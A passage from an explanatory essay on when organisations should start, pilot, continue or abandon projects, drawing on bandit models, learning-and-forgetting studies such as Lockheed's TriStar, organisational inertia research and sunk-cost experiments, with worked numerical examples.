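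Research projects may be an exception to the rule that organisations should be slow to leave. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm that is unsure both whether its research will succeed and how much a success would earn. As in Dixit's model, the firm starts late, but it may stop quickly when the outlook worsens, sometimes while the research still has a positive expected profit. An organisation whose upside projects are mainly research should therefore not assume that the lower end of its range is as low as in the ten-team example.

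### Why a ranking of projects can fail

Many organisations score each project and work on the ones with the highest scores. This is exactly right in a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, where someone repeatedly chooses among several projects and learns about a project only by working on it. Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that each project can have its own score, now called the *Gittins index*, and that the best plan is always to work on the project with the highest one. The index is the smallest one-off payment for which the person would give up the project. It depends only on that project and on how heavily the person discounts the future, so nobody has to compare combinations of projects.

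Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, proved that no such score exists once switching has a cost, even if the cost is the same for every project and each project is allowed two scores, one for when it is the current project and one for when it isn't. The cost of returning to a project matters only if the person might want to return, and that depends on the alternative. A high cost of returning is a reason to stay if the alternative could fail, but it is irrelevant if even the alternative's worst result would be better than the current project. The current project's score would therefore have to change with the alternative.

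Their proof ends with an example in which each project has some chance of being good. A project pays an amount equal to that chance in its first period, and afterwards 1 per period forever if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The current project has an 18 percent chance of being good and the alternative has a 54 percent chance. A reward loses half its value with each period of delay, and switching costs 0.5. Any score that gives the right answer in simpler comparisons would have to be 0.300 for the current project and 0.302 for the alternative, so the higher score favors switching. But switching at once is worth 0.580, while trying the current project for one more period and switching only if it turns out to be bad is worth 0.592. Waiting is better because the person will never return to such a weak project after leaving it, so this is the last chance to find out whether it is good.

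The difference in this example is tiny, and Banks and Sundaram did not study how much an organisation would typically lose by using scores. Their result also does not rule out every kind of ranking. They cite Weitzman (1979), in which a simple index remains optimal if a project has a cost only the first time someone uses it. An organisation may be close to this case if its teams keep their new skills after retraining and can later switch back and forth freely. When every switch has a cost, *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* computes two numbers per project, one for continuing it and one for switching to it, which describe part of the best policy. Managers with only a handful of projects can compare complete plans directly, as in the calculations above.

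### When only trying reveals the truth

Waiting is useless if the evidence will come only from work on the upside scenario. For instance, an organisation may not learn whether customers want a new service until it offers one. In that case, uncertainty is a reason to start earlier.

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) introduced a model that many later papers use. In it, a decision-maker chooses at every moment between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project pays a steady *s* per year. The risky project is either good or bad. A good one pays lump sums at random times, on average *λ* times a year, and its average payoff is *g* per year, which is more than *s*. A bad one never pays, so a single success proves that the project is good. The decision-maker discounts future payoffs at a rate *r* per year and gives the risky project a probability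 *p* of being good.

Trying the risky project costs *s* − *pg* a year in expected payoff. In return, a success arrives at a rate of *λp* a year. After it, the decision-maker earns *g* instead of *s* for good, and that improvement is worth (*g* − *s*)/*r* today. At the cutoff the cost and the benefit of trying are equal:

*s* − *pg* = *λp*(*g* − *s*)/*r*

Solving for *p* gives the cutoff that Klein and Rady (2010), in *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, report in a slightly different form:

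*p*\* = *rs* / (*rg* + *λ*(*g* − *s*))

With *s* = 1, *g* = 3, *r* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.1 / (0.3 + 1) = 0.08. Someone who ignored the value of learning would compare only the current payoffs, *pg* and *s*, and stop at *s*/*g*, or 0.33. At a probability of 0.2, the risky project yields 0.6 a year on average and the safe one yields 1, but the risky one is still worth trying for a while.

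The difference depends on patience and on the speed of learning. If *r* is 1 instead of 0.1, so that the decision-maker cares little about later years, the cutoff rises to 0.25. The cutoff is also 0.25 if *r* stays at 0.1 but successes come once in 20 years on average and are each ten times as large, which keeps *g* at 3.

The model also shows when to give up. As long as no success comes, the odds that the project is good shrink by a factor of *e*^(−*λ*) each year, here about 0.61. Starting from even odds:

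| Years without success | Probability that the project is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 5 | 8% |

The decision-maker should stop after almost exactly five years, whereas someone who looked only at current payoffs would stop after about 17 months. Even waiting five years will sometimes mean abandoning a good project, since a good project has a 1 in 12 chance of producing nothing in that time. That mistake is permanent because nobody learns anything more about the project after stopping.

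In this model, a lack of news is a bad sign because only a success can settle the question. For other projects, the decisive news is a failure. A new type of factory, for example, may run smoothly for years before a fatal flaw appears. Each year without a failure is then a good sign, and the organisation should continue until something breaks. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) finds that the same kind of cutoff applies in both situations and depends only on whichever type of news arrives faster.

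Lizzeri and colleagues mainly ask what changes when people can learn about a project without running it. For example, an investor can study companies she doesn't own, and a government can evaluate a policy it hasn't adopted. They show that when research and operation are completely separate, the decision-maker should always run the project with the higher current expected payoff and do the learning on the side. With the numbers above, the cutoff for running the risky project would then be 0.33 again instead of 0.08. The decision-maker also eventually finds the better project, which isn't guaranteed when running a project is the only way to learn about it. So before an organisation starts a loss-making pilot to learn something, it should check whether market research or somebody else's records could answer the question.

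### A pilot with one team

The ten-team organisation can use the same logic. Say that it can find out which scenario it is in only by having at least one team do upside work for a year. It sends one of its six spare teams. In the base case that team loses 9 units, pays 6 to move and 6 to return, and the pilot costs 21 in all. In the upside scenario the team gains 78 over three years. The other five spare teams then follow a year later and gain 50 each, another 250. The pilot is worthwhile above a probability of

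21 / (21 + 328) = 0.06

At the original probability of 10 percent, moving the teams permanently would be a clear mistake, but the pilot gains 13.9 units on average. Most of this gain comes from the five teams that have not yet moved. If no other teams could follow, the pilot would be worth running only at probabilities above 21 percent.

Each of the five teams outside the pilot faces the earlier choice of moving now and perhaps having to move back, or waiting a year to learn whether the upside scenario is real. The organisation should therefore do nothing when the scenario's probability is below 0.06, run a pilot between 0.06 and 0.43, and move all six spare teams at once above 0.43.

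If a late start cuts the upside yield to 15 a year, a pilot is useful only at probabilities between 0.11 and 0.27. The five teams that follow gain 20 each instead of 50, so the pilot's information is worth less and waiting for it does more harm. A closing window is therefore a reason to avoid long pilots as well as waiting.

These figures assume that a pilot with one team can show which scenario is real. If upside work needs at least six teams to produce anything, as in one of the earlier variations, a single team will fail in either scenario, and the managers will learn nothing from the failure. They might wrongly conclude that the upside scenario isn't real. A useful pilot has to be large enough, and similar enough to the full project, that its result would differ between the two scenarios.

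### When to expand or end a pilot

A real pilot rarely gives a clear answer after exactly a year. Its results vary from month to month, and the managers have to decide when they have seen enough. Kwon and Lippman (2010) study this decision in *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating*. Their firm runs a small project that makes a profit on average if conditions are good and a loss if they are bad. The results are noisy, so the firm can't be sure which conditions it faces. At any time it can continue the pilot, close it for good, or spend a fixed sum to expand it. In the basic version of the model, it can't undo an expansion.

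The best policy has two thresholds for the probability that conditions are good. The firm expands if the probability rises to the upper threshold and closes the pilot if it falls to the lower one. Between the two, the firm keeps the pilot running, even in months when the pilot loses money, because the firm may soon learn enough to decide on a much larger investment.

Kwon and Lippman mention the American steelmaker Nucor, which was the first to adopt a technique for continuously casting thin slabs of steel. Nucor didn't know whether the technique would work or whether customers would want the steel. It built a pilot plant in 1989 and, after that succeeded, several more from 1992 onwards. The equipment was useless outside the steel industry, so an early expansion would have been hard to undo. A company can also start by renting a facility or outsourcing the work. It earns less that way, but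 it can easily stop or buy its own equipment later.

Kwon and Lippman found that noisier results can shorten a pilot as well as lengthen it. With more noise, each month's results contain less information, so the probability takes longer to reach a given threshold. But slower learning also makes continuing less valuable, so the two thresholds move closer together and the firm decides with less certainty.

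A calculation with made-up thresholds shows how the two effects compete. Suppose managers start at a probability of 50 percent, expand at 95 percent or stop at 5 percent, and need 12 months on average to reach either threshold. If the noise doubles, collecting the same evidence takes four times as long, so with the same thresholds they would need 48 months. If the added noise moves the best thresholds to 80 and 20 percent, they need about 15 months, and if it moves them to 70 and 30 percent, they need only about 6.

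When there is little noise to begin with, the first effect is stronger, so a little more noise lengthens the pilot. When there is already a lot, the effect of more noise depends on the project's other features. A short pilot can therefore be sensible, because if another year would reveal almost nothing, the managers may as well decide now. They should also consider whether better measurement, such as asking customers why they bought instead of only counting sales, would be cheaper than another year of the pilot.

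### Learning from other organisations' pilots

If several organisations would benefit from the same information, each has a reason to let another run the pilot that produces it. Suppose two organisations with ten teams each face the same scenario and can observe each other's results. An organisation that runs the pilot loses 21 units in the base case and gains 328 in the upside scenario. If it only watches the other's pilot, it loses nothing and gains 300, because all six of its spare teams can follow after a year. When the probability of the upside scenario is below 0.43, each would rather watch.

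When the probability of the upside scenario is between 0.06 and 0.43, either organisation would run the pilot if it were sure that the other would not, which is the volunteer's dilemma again. Below 0.06, neither will run it alone. For both organisations together, however, the pilot gains 628 units in the upside scenario and loses 21 in the base case, so it is worthwhile above 21/649, or about 0.03. Between 0.03 and 0.06, they therefore both stay with their floor projects and never find out what a shared pilot would have shown.

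Keller and colleagues show that this holds generally in their model when all the risky projects are of the same type. If the players base their decisions only on the current probability, they experiment too little in every equilibrium. The total amount of experimentation is closer to what is best for the group when they share the burden more equally. If they take turns and change roles often enough, they can learn almost as much as they should, but too slowly. As with a shared floor, real organisations can avoid this by agreeing who goes first and who helps to pay.

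The model exaggerates the problem in some cases. When a single success is conclusive, a player who finds one has no further use for the others' experiments. Keller and Rady, in *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, study a version in which bad projects also produce successes, but less often than good ones. All equilibria then have an "encouragement effect", where a player has an additional reason to experiment because a promising result may persuade the others to experiment too, giving everybody more information.

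An organisation with better safe projects is less likely to be the first to try a risky one. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options*, gave two players different safe payoffs. If the difference is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player tries the risky project only when the probability that it is good is above a cutoff, and the player with the better safe option experiments less. In the formula for a single decision-maker, raising the safe payoff from 1 to 2, with the other numbers unchanged, raises the cutoff from 0.08 to 0.25. An organisation with a higher safe payoff gives up more each year that it tries the risky project, and gains less if the project turns out to be good.

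Das and colleagues suggest this as a reason new technologies often come from startups rather than market leaders. This is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much of the pattern this effect explains. A market leader may also experiment less because its managers are complacent or because it sees little of what happens outside its own market. Firms differ in their skill at experimenting too. In a related model by Das and colleagues, *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (2019), one player learns from the risky project more efficiently than the other. The total amount of experimentation is the same in all equilibria, but the time it takes to find the answer varies.

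Free-riding does less harm when organisations test rival ideas. Klein and Rady consider two drug companies, one of which thinks a virus causes a disease while the other thinks a bacterium does. In the simplest version of their model, exactly one of them is right. With the numbers used above, each company pursues its own idea as long as it gives that idea at least a one in three chance. The two chances add up to 1, so they can't both be below one third, and at least one company is always working until somebody succeeds. Some free-riding remains, because the two companies together would do best if each continued down to a chance of 0.26. But they always find the truth eventually, whereas two companies testing the same idea might both give up too soon. If both ideas might be wrong, for instance because the disease is genetic, the companies may stop before they learn the answer.

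## Momentum in running projects

Managers who oppose moving a team often argue that its project has momentum. A team that has worked together for two years has skills, partners and half-finished work, and it would lose much of this by stopping. The decision should take this *productive momentum* into account. But a project can also continue out of *inertia*, because its budget line exists, its staff are in post, and nobody has asked whether to renew it. Inertia adds nothing to what the project yields.

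### How much a stopped team forgets

The first published *learning curve* came from aircraft factories. In 1936, T. P. Wright observed that each plane took less labour as a factory built more of them, and engineers came to expect a fall of about 20 percent with each doubling of the total. This view assumes that experience lasts for ever, so a factory that stops for a year can resume where it left off. Benkard (2000) tested this in *Learning and Forgetting*, using Lockheed's records for the L-1011 TriStar airliner. Lockheed built 250 TriStars between 1970 and 1984.

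Military factories tend to build identical planes at a steady rate, which makes forgetting hard to detect, but Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. The 112th plane, in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours of labour, about one sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak with the 181st plane in March 1980.

Benkard's explanation is that Lockheed was losing experience. A company that lays off workers when orders fall often can't get the same people back when orders recover. Lockheed's contract with the machinists' union made this worse by giving senior workers a claim on better jobs and letting them displace junior workers during layoffs. One vacancy could put up to ten people into unfamiliar work.

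In Benkard's model, experience changes from month to month as follows:

experience this month = *d* × experience last month + planes built last month

The number *d* is the share of experience that survives a month. Benkard estimates it at 0.96, so 61 percent survives a year. Labour per plane falls by about 35 percent each time retained experience doubles. A learning curve that allows for forgetting left less than a quarter as much variation unexplained as the traditional one did.

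Forgetting explained the peak in labour per plane better than the obvious alternatives did. The peak came more than two years after Lockheed's workers went on strike in late 1977. It also came when output was high again, whereas keeping idle workers on the payroll would have made labour per plane peak when output was lowest. Wages and materials prices explained little once the model included forgetting.

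Benkard's estimates imply these losses for a factory that stops completely:

| Length of pause | Experience left | Extra labour for the next plane |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 88% | 8% |
| 6 months | 78% | 17% |
| 12 months | 61% | 36% |
| 24 months | 38% | 85% |

Lockheed slowed down but never stopped for a year, so the lower rows go beyond his data.

Estimates of knowledge loss in other industries differ widely. During the Second World War, American shipyards built large numbers of Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel. The blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* (kingcnut) cites a 1990 estimate that these yards lost 15 to 25 percent of their knowledge a month, which would leave at most 14 percent after a year. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) went back to records in the National Archives, accounted for changes in the mix of ships, and found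 far lower rates that "may well be zero".

Some of the apparent learning may also have other causes. An earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997), examined Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker had risen sharply. Much of the rise coincided with more equipment per worker and lower-quality ships, which were more likely to develop fractures that endangered their crews.

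Benkard doubts that forgetting matters in every industry where people learn. Researchers had documented it in aircraft manufacturing, shipbuilding and service franchises, all of which rely heavily on labour, depend on the skill of individual workers and lose staff quickly. An organisation whose work has these features should take productive momentum seriously. One whose knowledge is mostly in software or written procedures would probably lose less from a pause.

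### Where a switching cost of 6 comes from

In the base case, a floor team's yield of 10 is what an experienced team produces, so adding a bonus for momentum would count that experience twice. Momentum needs separate treatment when a team starts new work, returns to old work or leaves something unfinished.

If a team's output on an upside project rises in a straight line from zero to its normal level over six months, the team produces half of what it normally would in that time and so loses a quarter of a year's yield. When the upside scenario has a probability of 0.5, an upside team's yield averages 15.5 units a year, so the loss is 3.9 units. Closing the old work, for instance by handing over customers, might take another four months of the team's time, which is worth 2 units at the average floor yield of 6 units a year. The total is about 6 units, the loss per team used in the earlier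 calculations.

Treating the switching cost as the same in both scenarios is an approximation. The slow start loses 7.5 units in the upside scenario but only 0.25 in the base case, where an upside team produces almost nothing. If closing the old work loses another 2 units in either scenario, the switching cost is 9.5 units in the upside scenario and 2.25 in the base case. For a now-or-never move with a three-year horizon, using these separate figures instead of a single one lowers the break-even probability only from 0.30 to 0.28.

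A team loses less by switching if it can use what it already knows. In 1978, Lockheed began building a shorter version of the L-1011 on the same production line. Benkard estimates that about 70 percent of experience carried over between the two versions, and that the first plane of the new version needed about 25 percent more labour than another plane of the old version would have. A team in a similar position would start its new work at 80 percent of normal output instead of zero. It would lose 0.8 units to the slow start instead of 3.9, and about 3 units to the whole switch.

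When two upside projects promise similar yields, the organisation should therefore prefer the one closer to its teams' existing skills. BioNTech probably benefited from this, since its cancer therapies and coronavirus vaccine both used mRNA. But a project counts as closer only if the tasks are really the same. Benkard was surprised that as little as 70 percent carried over between two such similar planes, and he treats that figure as an upper limit for planes from different programmes.

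### A nearly finished project

Now suppose that a floor project needs another half-year of one team's work, and that finishing it would release 12 units in the base case or 2 in the upside scenario. An ordinary floor team would yield only 5 or 1 in that time. On upside work, the team would yield 0.5 or 15, ignoring the switching cost. By leaving before the project is finished, it loses 11.5 units in the base case and gains 13 in the upside scenario:

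break-even probability = 11.5 / (11.5 + 13) = 0.47

For an ordinary floor project it is 0.24. If the upside scenario has a probability between these two figures, the team should finish the project and then move.

What the organisation has already spent on the project does not enter this calculation. The result is the same whether the project has taken five months or five years, although people often feel that it should matter. What does matter is how much work is left:

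| Work left for one team | Loss in the base case from leaving now | Gain in the upside scenario | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11.9 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 3 months | 11.75 | 5.5 | 0.68 |
| 6 months | 11.5 | 13 | 0.47 |
| 12 months | 11 | 28 | 0.28 |

With a month to go, the team should finish unless the upside scenario is almost certain. With a year to go, the project is hardly better than ordinary floor work. A team can easily misjudge how much work remains. If it reports six months at every review, it will keep its people indefinitely as long as the probability of the upside scenario stays below 0.47, so managers should check its earlier estimates.

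They should also ask whether the unfinished work would still be useful after a pause. A clinical trial that stops halfway may be worthless, but a half-written manual can be finished later. Suppose the team could shelve the project, work on the upside project for half a year, and return if the base case holds. If finishing then takes 36 percent more work, as it would after a year's pause at Benkard's rate of forgetting, the team needs 0.68 of a year instead of 0.5. The base-case loss is then 6.3 units, which is the 6.8 units of floor work the team could have done in 0.68 of a year minus the 0.5 units it earned on the upside project. The gain in the upside scenario is still 13 units, so the break-even probability falls from 0.47 to 0.33.

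### Projects that continue because they exist

The TriStar also shows that productive momentum alone doesn't make a project worth doing. Lockheed cut the labour per plane by five sixths, yet the price rarely covered even the cost of building one more plane, and the programme lost several billion dollars.

Michael Hannan and John Freeman's theory of *structural inertia* (1984) is the best-known explanation of why organisations keep doing what they did before. Under the theory, customers, investors and regulators favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for their actions. Health-care providers, for example, have to be able to show that their doctors followed accepted forms of treatment (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991). To be this reliable, an organisation has to reproduce the same structure from day to day. It does so through formal goals and standard routines, which make it hard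 to change. Reliable organisations are more likely to survive, so most survivors resist change.

Inertia in this sense is relative to how fast an organisation's surroundings change. An organisation that needs two years to reorganise is flexible enough for an industry that changes every 20 years, but too slow for one that changes every year.

In later versions of the theory, one change tends to force others, and managers who can't see these connections beforehand underestimate how long a reorganisation will take. In the ten-team example, a slow start of 12 months instead of 6 would lose 7.75 units, bringing the total loss from switching to nearly 10. With a one-year horizon, the break-even probability would rise from 0.41 to 0.51.

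Hannan and Freeman explain why organisations resist change in general. Amburgey and Miner (1992), in *Strategic Momentum*, asked whether a particular action makes its own repetition more likely. They distinguished three kinds of momentum:

- *Repetitive momentum*: the organisation repeats an earlier action. A charity opens a clinic because it opened one last year.
- *Positional momentum*: the organisation acts to maintain or extend a position it already has. The charity opens a clinic because it is the main provider in the district.
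- *Contextual momentum*: a general feature of the organisation, such as its structure, keeps pushing it the same way. The charity opens a clinic because its largest department exists to run them.

Amburgey and Miner followed 262 large firms over 29 years and found that a merger made later mergers of the same type more likely, an effect they called repetitive momentum.

Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2008), in *Momentum or deceleration?*, challenge this kind of finding. They argue that changes become less likely as they accumulate, and that hidden differences between organisations can make the opposite seem true. Suppose that half of all firms have a 40 percent chance of merging each year, the other half have a 5 percent chance, and no merger ever causes another. Of the firms that merged this year, 36 percent will merge again next year, compared with 19 percent of those that didn't. A researcher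 who can't tell the two kinds of firm apart would mistake this gap for momentum. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode had already complained in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change* (2002) that studies of change gave inconsistent results.

The dispute isn't settled. *Temporal Dynamics in Acquisition Behavior* (Keil, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the basic finding that acquisitions lead to more acquisitions of the same type. It explains the exceptions by *activity load*, the amount of work a firm already has from recent acquisitions. Even if repetitive momentum is real, a firm may repeat an action because it has learned to do it well. Repetition is therefore a reason to examine a project, but only weak evidence for stopping it.

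### What reliability is worth

Inertia can be defended as a by-product of useful routines. According to a profile of Hannan by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002), people value reliability and accountability, and predictable routines strengthen both. Aircraft executives told Benkard they believed that even changes meant to raise efficiency could lower productivity by upsetting workers' routines.

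This reply is persuasive for floor projects, which exist to be reliable. With only four floor teams left, the ten-team organisation exceeds its floor by only 6 units in the base case. If repeated reviews and reorganisations lowered those teams' output by more than 15 percent, the organisation would have to close. It should leave these teams alone between reviews, even if that means missing some improvements.

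The reply is much weaker for the six spare teams. It is also a better reason to keep the way a project works than to keep the project itself. Inert organisations may have survived more often in the past, but most of them did not face an upside scenario in which a floor team's yield drops from 10 to 2.

### When an upside project gathers momentum

Upside teams also learn, which can be a reason to start early. Suppose that in the upside scenario an upside team yields 20 in its first year, 30 in its second and 40 in its third, instead of 30 every year. The three-year total is still 90, so the break-even probability for a now-or-never move is unchanged. But a team that starts a year late yields only 50, because it misses its third year. In that year it would have yielded 38 units more than a floor team, compared with 28 more if yields were constant. If the true scenario will become known in a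 year and the move is final, the threshold for moving now therefore falls from 0.54 to 0.46.

A late start removes good years from a project only if the project has a fixed end, such as the expiry of a patent or the arrival of competitors. If the project can run for as long as the organisation likes, a late start postpones those years.

Early effort also has to continue. If an upside team forgets at the rate Benkard found, a pilot that ends and restarts two years later keeps only 38 percent of its experience. Benkard also calculated that if Lockheed had built a single version of the TriStar, doubling the rate from 20 planes a year to 40 would have cut average labour per plane by 13 percent, because it would have lost less experience between planes. An organisation that expects an upside project to build on its own progress should therefore avoid spreading the work thinly over many years.

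To people working on a project, enthusiasm can feel the same as rising output. *From Persistence to Pursuit*, a ten-month study of an organisation trying to change its culture, distinguishes inertia from the energy with which people pursue a change. That energy may help a project, but it is different from rising output. In *Champions, converts, doubters, and defectors*, researchers surveyed employees early in a company's move to *lean manufacturing*, a method of reducing waste in production, and again a year later. People who had supported the change throughout felt more momentum than those who had come to support it later. People who had turned against it felt less momentum than those who had doubted it all along.

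Two employees who hold the same opinion of a project today can thus disagree about its momentum because they started from different opinions. Asking a team whether it has momentum mostly measures how its members feel. To find out whether early effort makes later effort more productive, the organisation has to compare the team's current monthly output with its monthly output at the start.

### Measuring the difference

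Several records that most organisations could keep help to separate productive momentum from inertia:

| What to measure | Suggests productive momentum | Suggests inertia |
|---|---|---|
| Output after an interruption | Takes months to recover | Returns to normal within days |
| Output of newcomers | Well below that of experienced members for months | About the same within weeks |
| Estimates of the work left | Shrink as the team works | Stay the same from review to review |
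| Renewal decisions | More frequent after good results | Equally frequent after good and bad results |

Interruptions are especially useful because nobody has to arrange them. Most teams eventually stop for a few weeks because of illness, a delayed delivery or a loan of staff to another project. As at Calship, managers need to check that quality and equipment stayed the same, or they may mistake the effects of new machines or careless work for skill.

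Suppose the organisation renewed 18 of 20 projects that met their targets and 17 of 20 that missed them. Results then made almost no difference to renewal, and something else was keeping the projects going. There may be a good reason, such as a floor that the organisation must protect, but somebody should be able to state it. The objection by Beck and colleagues applies here too, because some projects are better than others every year. Comparing what happened to the same project after its good and bad years avoids part of this problem.

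Managers can also estimate the yield lost in restarting an abandoned floor team from how long newcomers take to reach full output. If newcomers need six months, the loss is about a quarter of the team's yearly yield, or 2.5 units in the base case. If they need three weeks, it is about 0.3 units. A manager who claims that a pause would do much more damage should be able to name the customer, partner or permit that the organisation would lose.

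## Sunk costs

Managers who can't name anything that a pause would damage often argue instead that the organisation has put too much into the project to leave it now. A *sunk cost* is spending that the organisation can't recover, whatever it decides. The standard rule in economics is to ignore sunk costs when choosing between options, because they are the same under every option.

Suppose the organisation has spent 40 units on training and equipping one floor team, and can get none of it back. With a switching cost of 6 and a three-year horizon, moving the team now instead of never gains 78 units in the upside scenario and loses 33 in the base case, so the break-even probability is 0.30. A complete account would subtract the 40 units from both options, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. People who count sunk costs subtract them only from the option of leaving, because that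 is when the money seems wasted. Moving then looks worthwhile only if

78*p* − 33(1 − *p*) > 40

that is, when *p* is above 73/111, or 0.66. The more the organisation has spent, the larger the error:

| Past spending wrongly counted | Apparent break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 0.66 |
| 60 | 0.84 |
| 78 | 1.00 |

Suppose the upside scenario starts at 10 percent, and an independent signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 arrives every six months. Leaving aside the value of waiting, the team should move after the second signal, when the probability reaches 50 percent. A manager who counts the 40 units waits for the third signal, and if the upside scenario is real, that six-month delay loses 14 units. A manager who counts more than 78 units will never move the team, even when certain that the scenario is real.

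### What is not sunk

Some past spending can be recovered through resale. If the team's equipment would sell for 10 units today and be worthless in three years, only 30 of the 40 units are sunk. The sale adds 10 units to the value of leaving and lowers the break-even probability from 0.30 to 0.21. Expensive equipment can therefore be a reason to leave, and to leave early, because its price may fall once other organisations leave the same work.

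Past spending may also have reduced the cost of finishing a project. That lower cost is a good reason to finish, as it was for the team with only a month of work left, but the amount already spent is not.

Past spending can also improve forecasts. If a project has used its whole budget of 20 units and is only half finished, the second half will probably cost about 20 more, instead of the planned 10. The money already spent is gone, but the higher forecast counts against continuing.

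### Theatre tickets and a plane nobody needs

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether people follow the rule. The first 60 people to ask for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre were charged $15, $13 or $8, in a random order set beforehand, without knowing they were in an experiment. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who were buying as couples, which left 54. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, those who had paid $13 used 3.32, and those who had paid $8 used 3.29. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

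The experiment used real money, but it is fairly weak evidence. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences in the first half are statistically significant only because Arkes and Blumer used a one-sided test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 discount, which is odd if people respond to the amount they have spent.

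The aircraft experiment found a much larger effect, but its subjects were students answering a questionnaire. They imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, another firm began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar but faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10 percent of the research funds to finish their own plane. In another group, only 10 of 60 would have spent $1 million to start developing such a plane after the competitor's had appeared. The result was the same when the new project would cost $10 million.

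Students who had already invested also gave their plane a higher chance of financial success, 41 percent on average, compared with 34 percent among those who had not. Sunk costs may therefore distort the estimated yields as well as add an imaginary loss to the decision. An organisation that leaves past spending out of its calculation can still be using estimates inflated by that spending.

Arkes and Blumer think people mainly want to avoid appearing wasteful. In one of their stories, someone has bought two identical ready meals, one for $3 and one for $5, and has to throw one away. Among 89 students, 21 would eat the $5 meal and 2 the $3 meal, while 66 had no preference. Arkes tested this explanation further in 1996. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* (Zhu and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of his studies and reproduced two of the results.

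Knowing the rule did not help people follow it. Arkes and Blumer also asked students to imagine that they had bought non-refundable tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more than the $100 one. A third of economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester still chose the $100 trip, about the same share as among psychology students who had never taken economics.

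The ski story may not measure sunk costs at all, however. In a later version, the students had won a free trip and could choose between the same two destinations. Although they had spent nothing, 44 of 86 (51%) chose the more expensive trip, which they expected to enjoy less, compared with 33 of 61 (54%) in an earlier group who had paid for both. Many of them may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

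### Spending or closeness to the end

The aircraft story mixes the effect of money already spent with the effect of being close to finished. The students who had spent $10 million were also 90 percent of the way to a finished plane. The comparison groups were at the beginning, and could not get a plane that had taken $10 million to develop for a tenth of the price.

Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied spending and completion separately. In their first experiment, 582 business students imagined running a company with $10 million budgeted for a material that would hide submarines from sonar. The students read that the company had spent $1 million, $5 million or $9 million, and that the project was 10, 50 or 90 percent complete. Some versions left out one or both of these facts. The students then gave the probability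 that they would authorise the next million:

| Spent so far | Average probability | Share complete | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 62% | 10% | 60% |
| $5 million | 68% | 50% | 64% |
| $9 million | 65% | 90% | 72% |

The differences for completion were statistically significant, but those for spending were not.

Students who had spent $9 million were more willing to release all the remaining money, but they also had the least left to release. Conlon and Garland removed this problem in a second experiment with 226 students. When the story mentioned a budget, the company had spent either $1 million out of $10 million or $9 million out of $18 million, so $9 million remained in both cases. The amount already spent then made almost no difference. Students put the probability of releasing the next million at 58 percent when the project was 90 percent complete and 40 percent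 when it was 10 percent complete.

Conlon and Garland suggest that finishing a project can replace making money as the goal, which they consider no more rational than counting sunk costs. But their stories left out the cost of the remaining work, and students could reasonably assume that a project 90 percent complete would cost little to finish. Some of them may have been sensibly weighing that small cost against the expected return.

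The ten-team organisation will therefore probably find it harder to leave a floor project with an end date than a service that runs indefinitely. A clinic that treats the same number of patients each year is never 90 percent complete, so the wish to finish is weaker. But managers can strengthen it by dividing the clinic's work into annual programmes, one of which is always close to its end.

### When the decision was your own

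*Escalation of commitment* means putting more resources into a course of action after it has started to go badly. Research on it began with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), which tested the effect of responsibility while keeping past spending the same for everyone. In the experiment, 240 business students played an executive in a company with falling income. Half chose whether consumer or industrial products should receive an extra $10 million for development, and the other half read that someone else had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division did well in half the cases and badly in the other half, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave far more to a failing division if they had picked it themselves.

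Later attempts to reproduce this have been less successful. In a paper in Economics and Business Review (2021), Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers gave a Polish translation of Staw's story to 425 people and analysed the answers of 365, after excluding those who answered very quickly or very slowly. They found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising division, whoever had made the first choice. Their sample was 50 percent larger than Staw's, but they did not ask participants to justify the first choice in writing, a step that may have strengthened the commitment of Staw's students. They also did not check whether participants had understood the story.

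The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's public record of replications lists this failure and a 2022 attempt with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plan before collecting data, reports partial support for Staw. The effect of responsibility therefore looks less reliable than its fame suggests. Conlon and Garland also found no effect of responsibility in their second experiment, and thought a short role-play probably doesn't make anyone feel very responsible. A director who has defended a project to the board for five years might react more strongly than any of these participants.

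The older literature as a whole is more favourable. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of more than 35 years of research. Escalation was stronger when people had already invested more money or time, when they were responsible for the first decision, and when the project was closer to completion. It was weaker when they had information about what else the resources could achieve. But a meta-analysis inherits the weaknesses of the experiments it combines. If spending and completion rose together in many of them, as they did in the aircraft story, combining them cannot show which of the two mattered.

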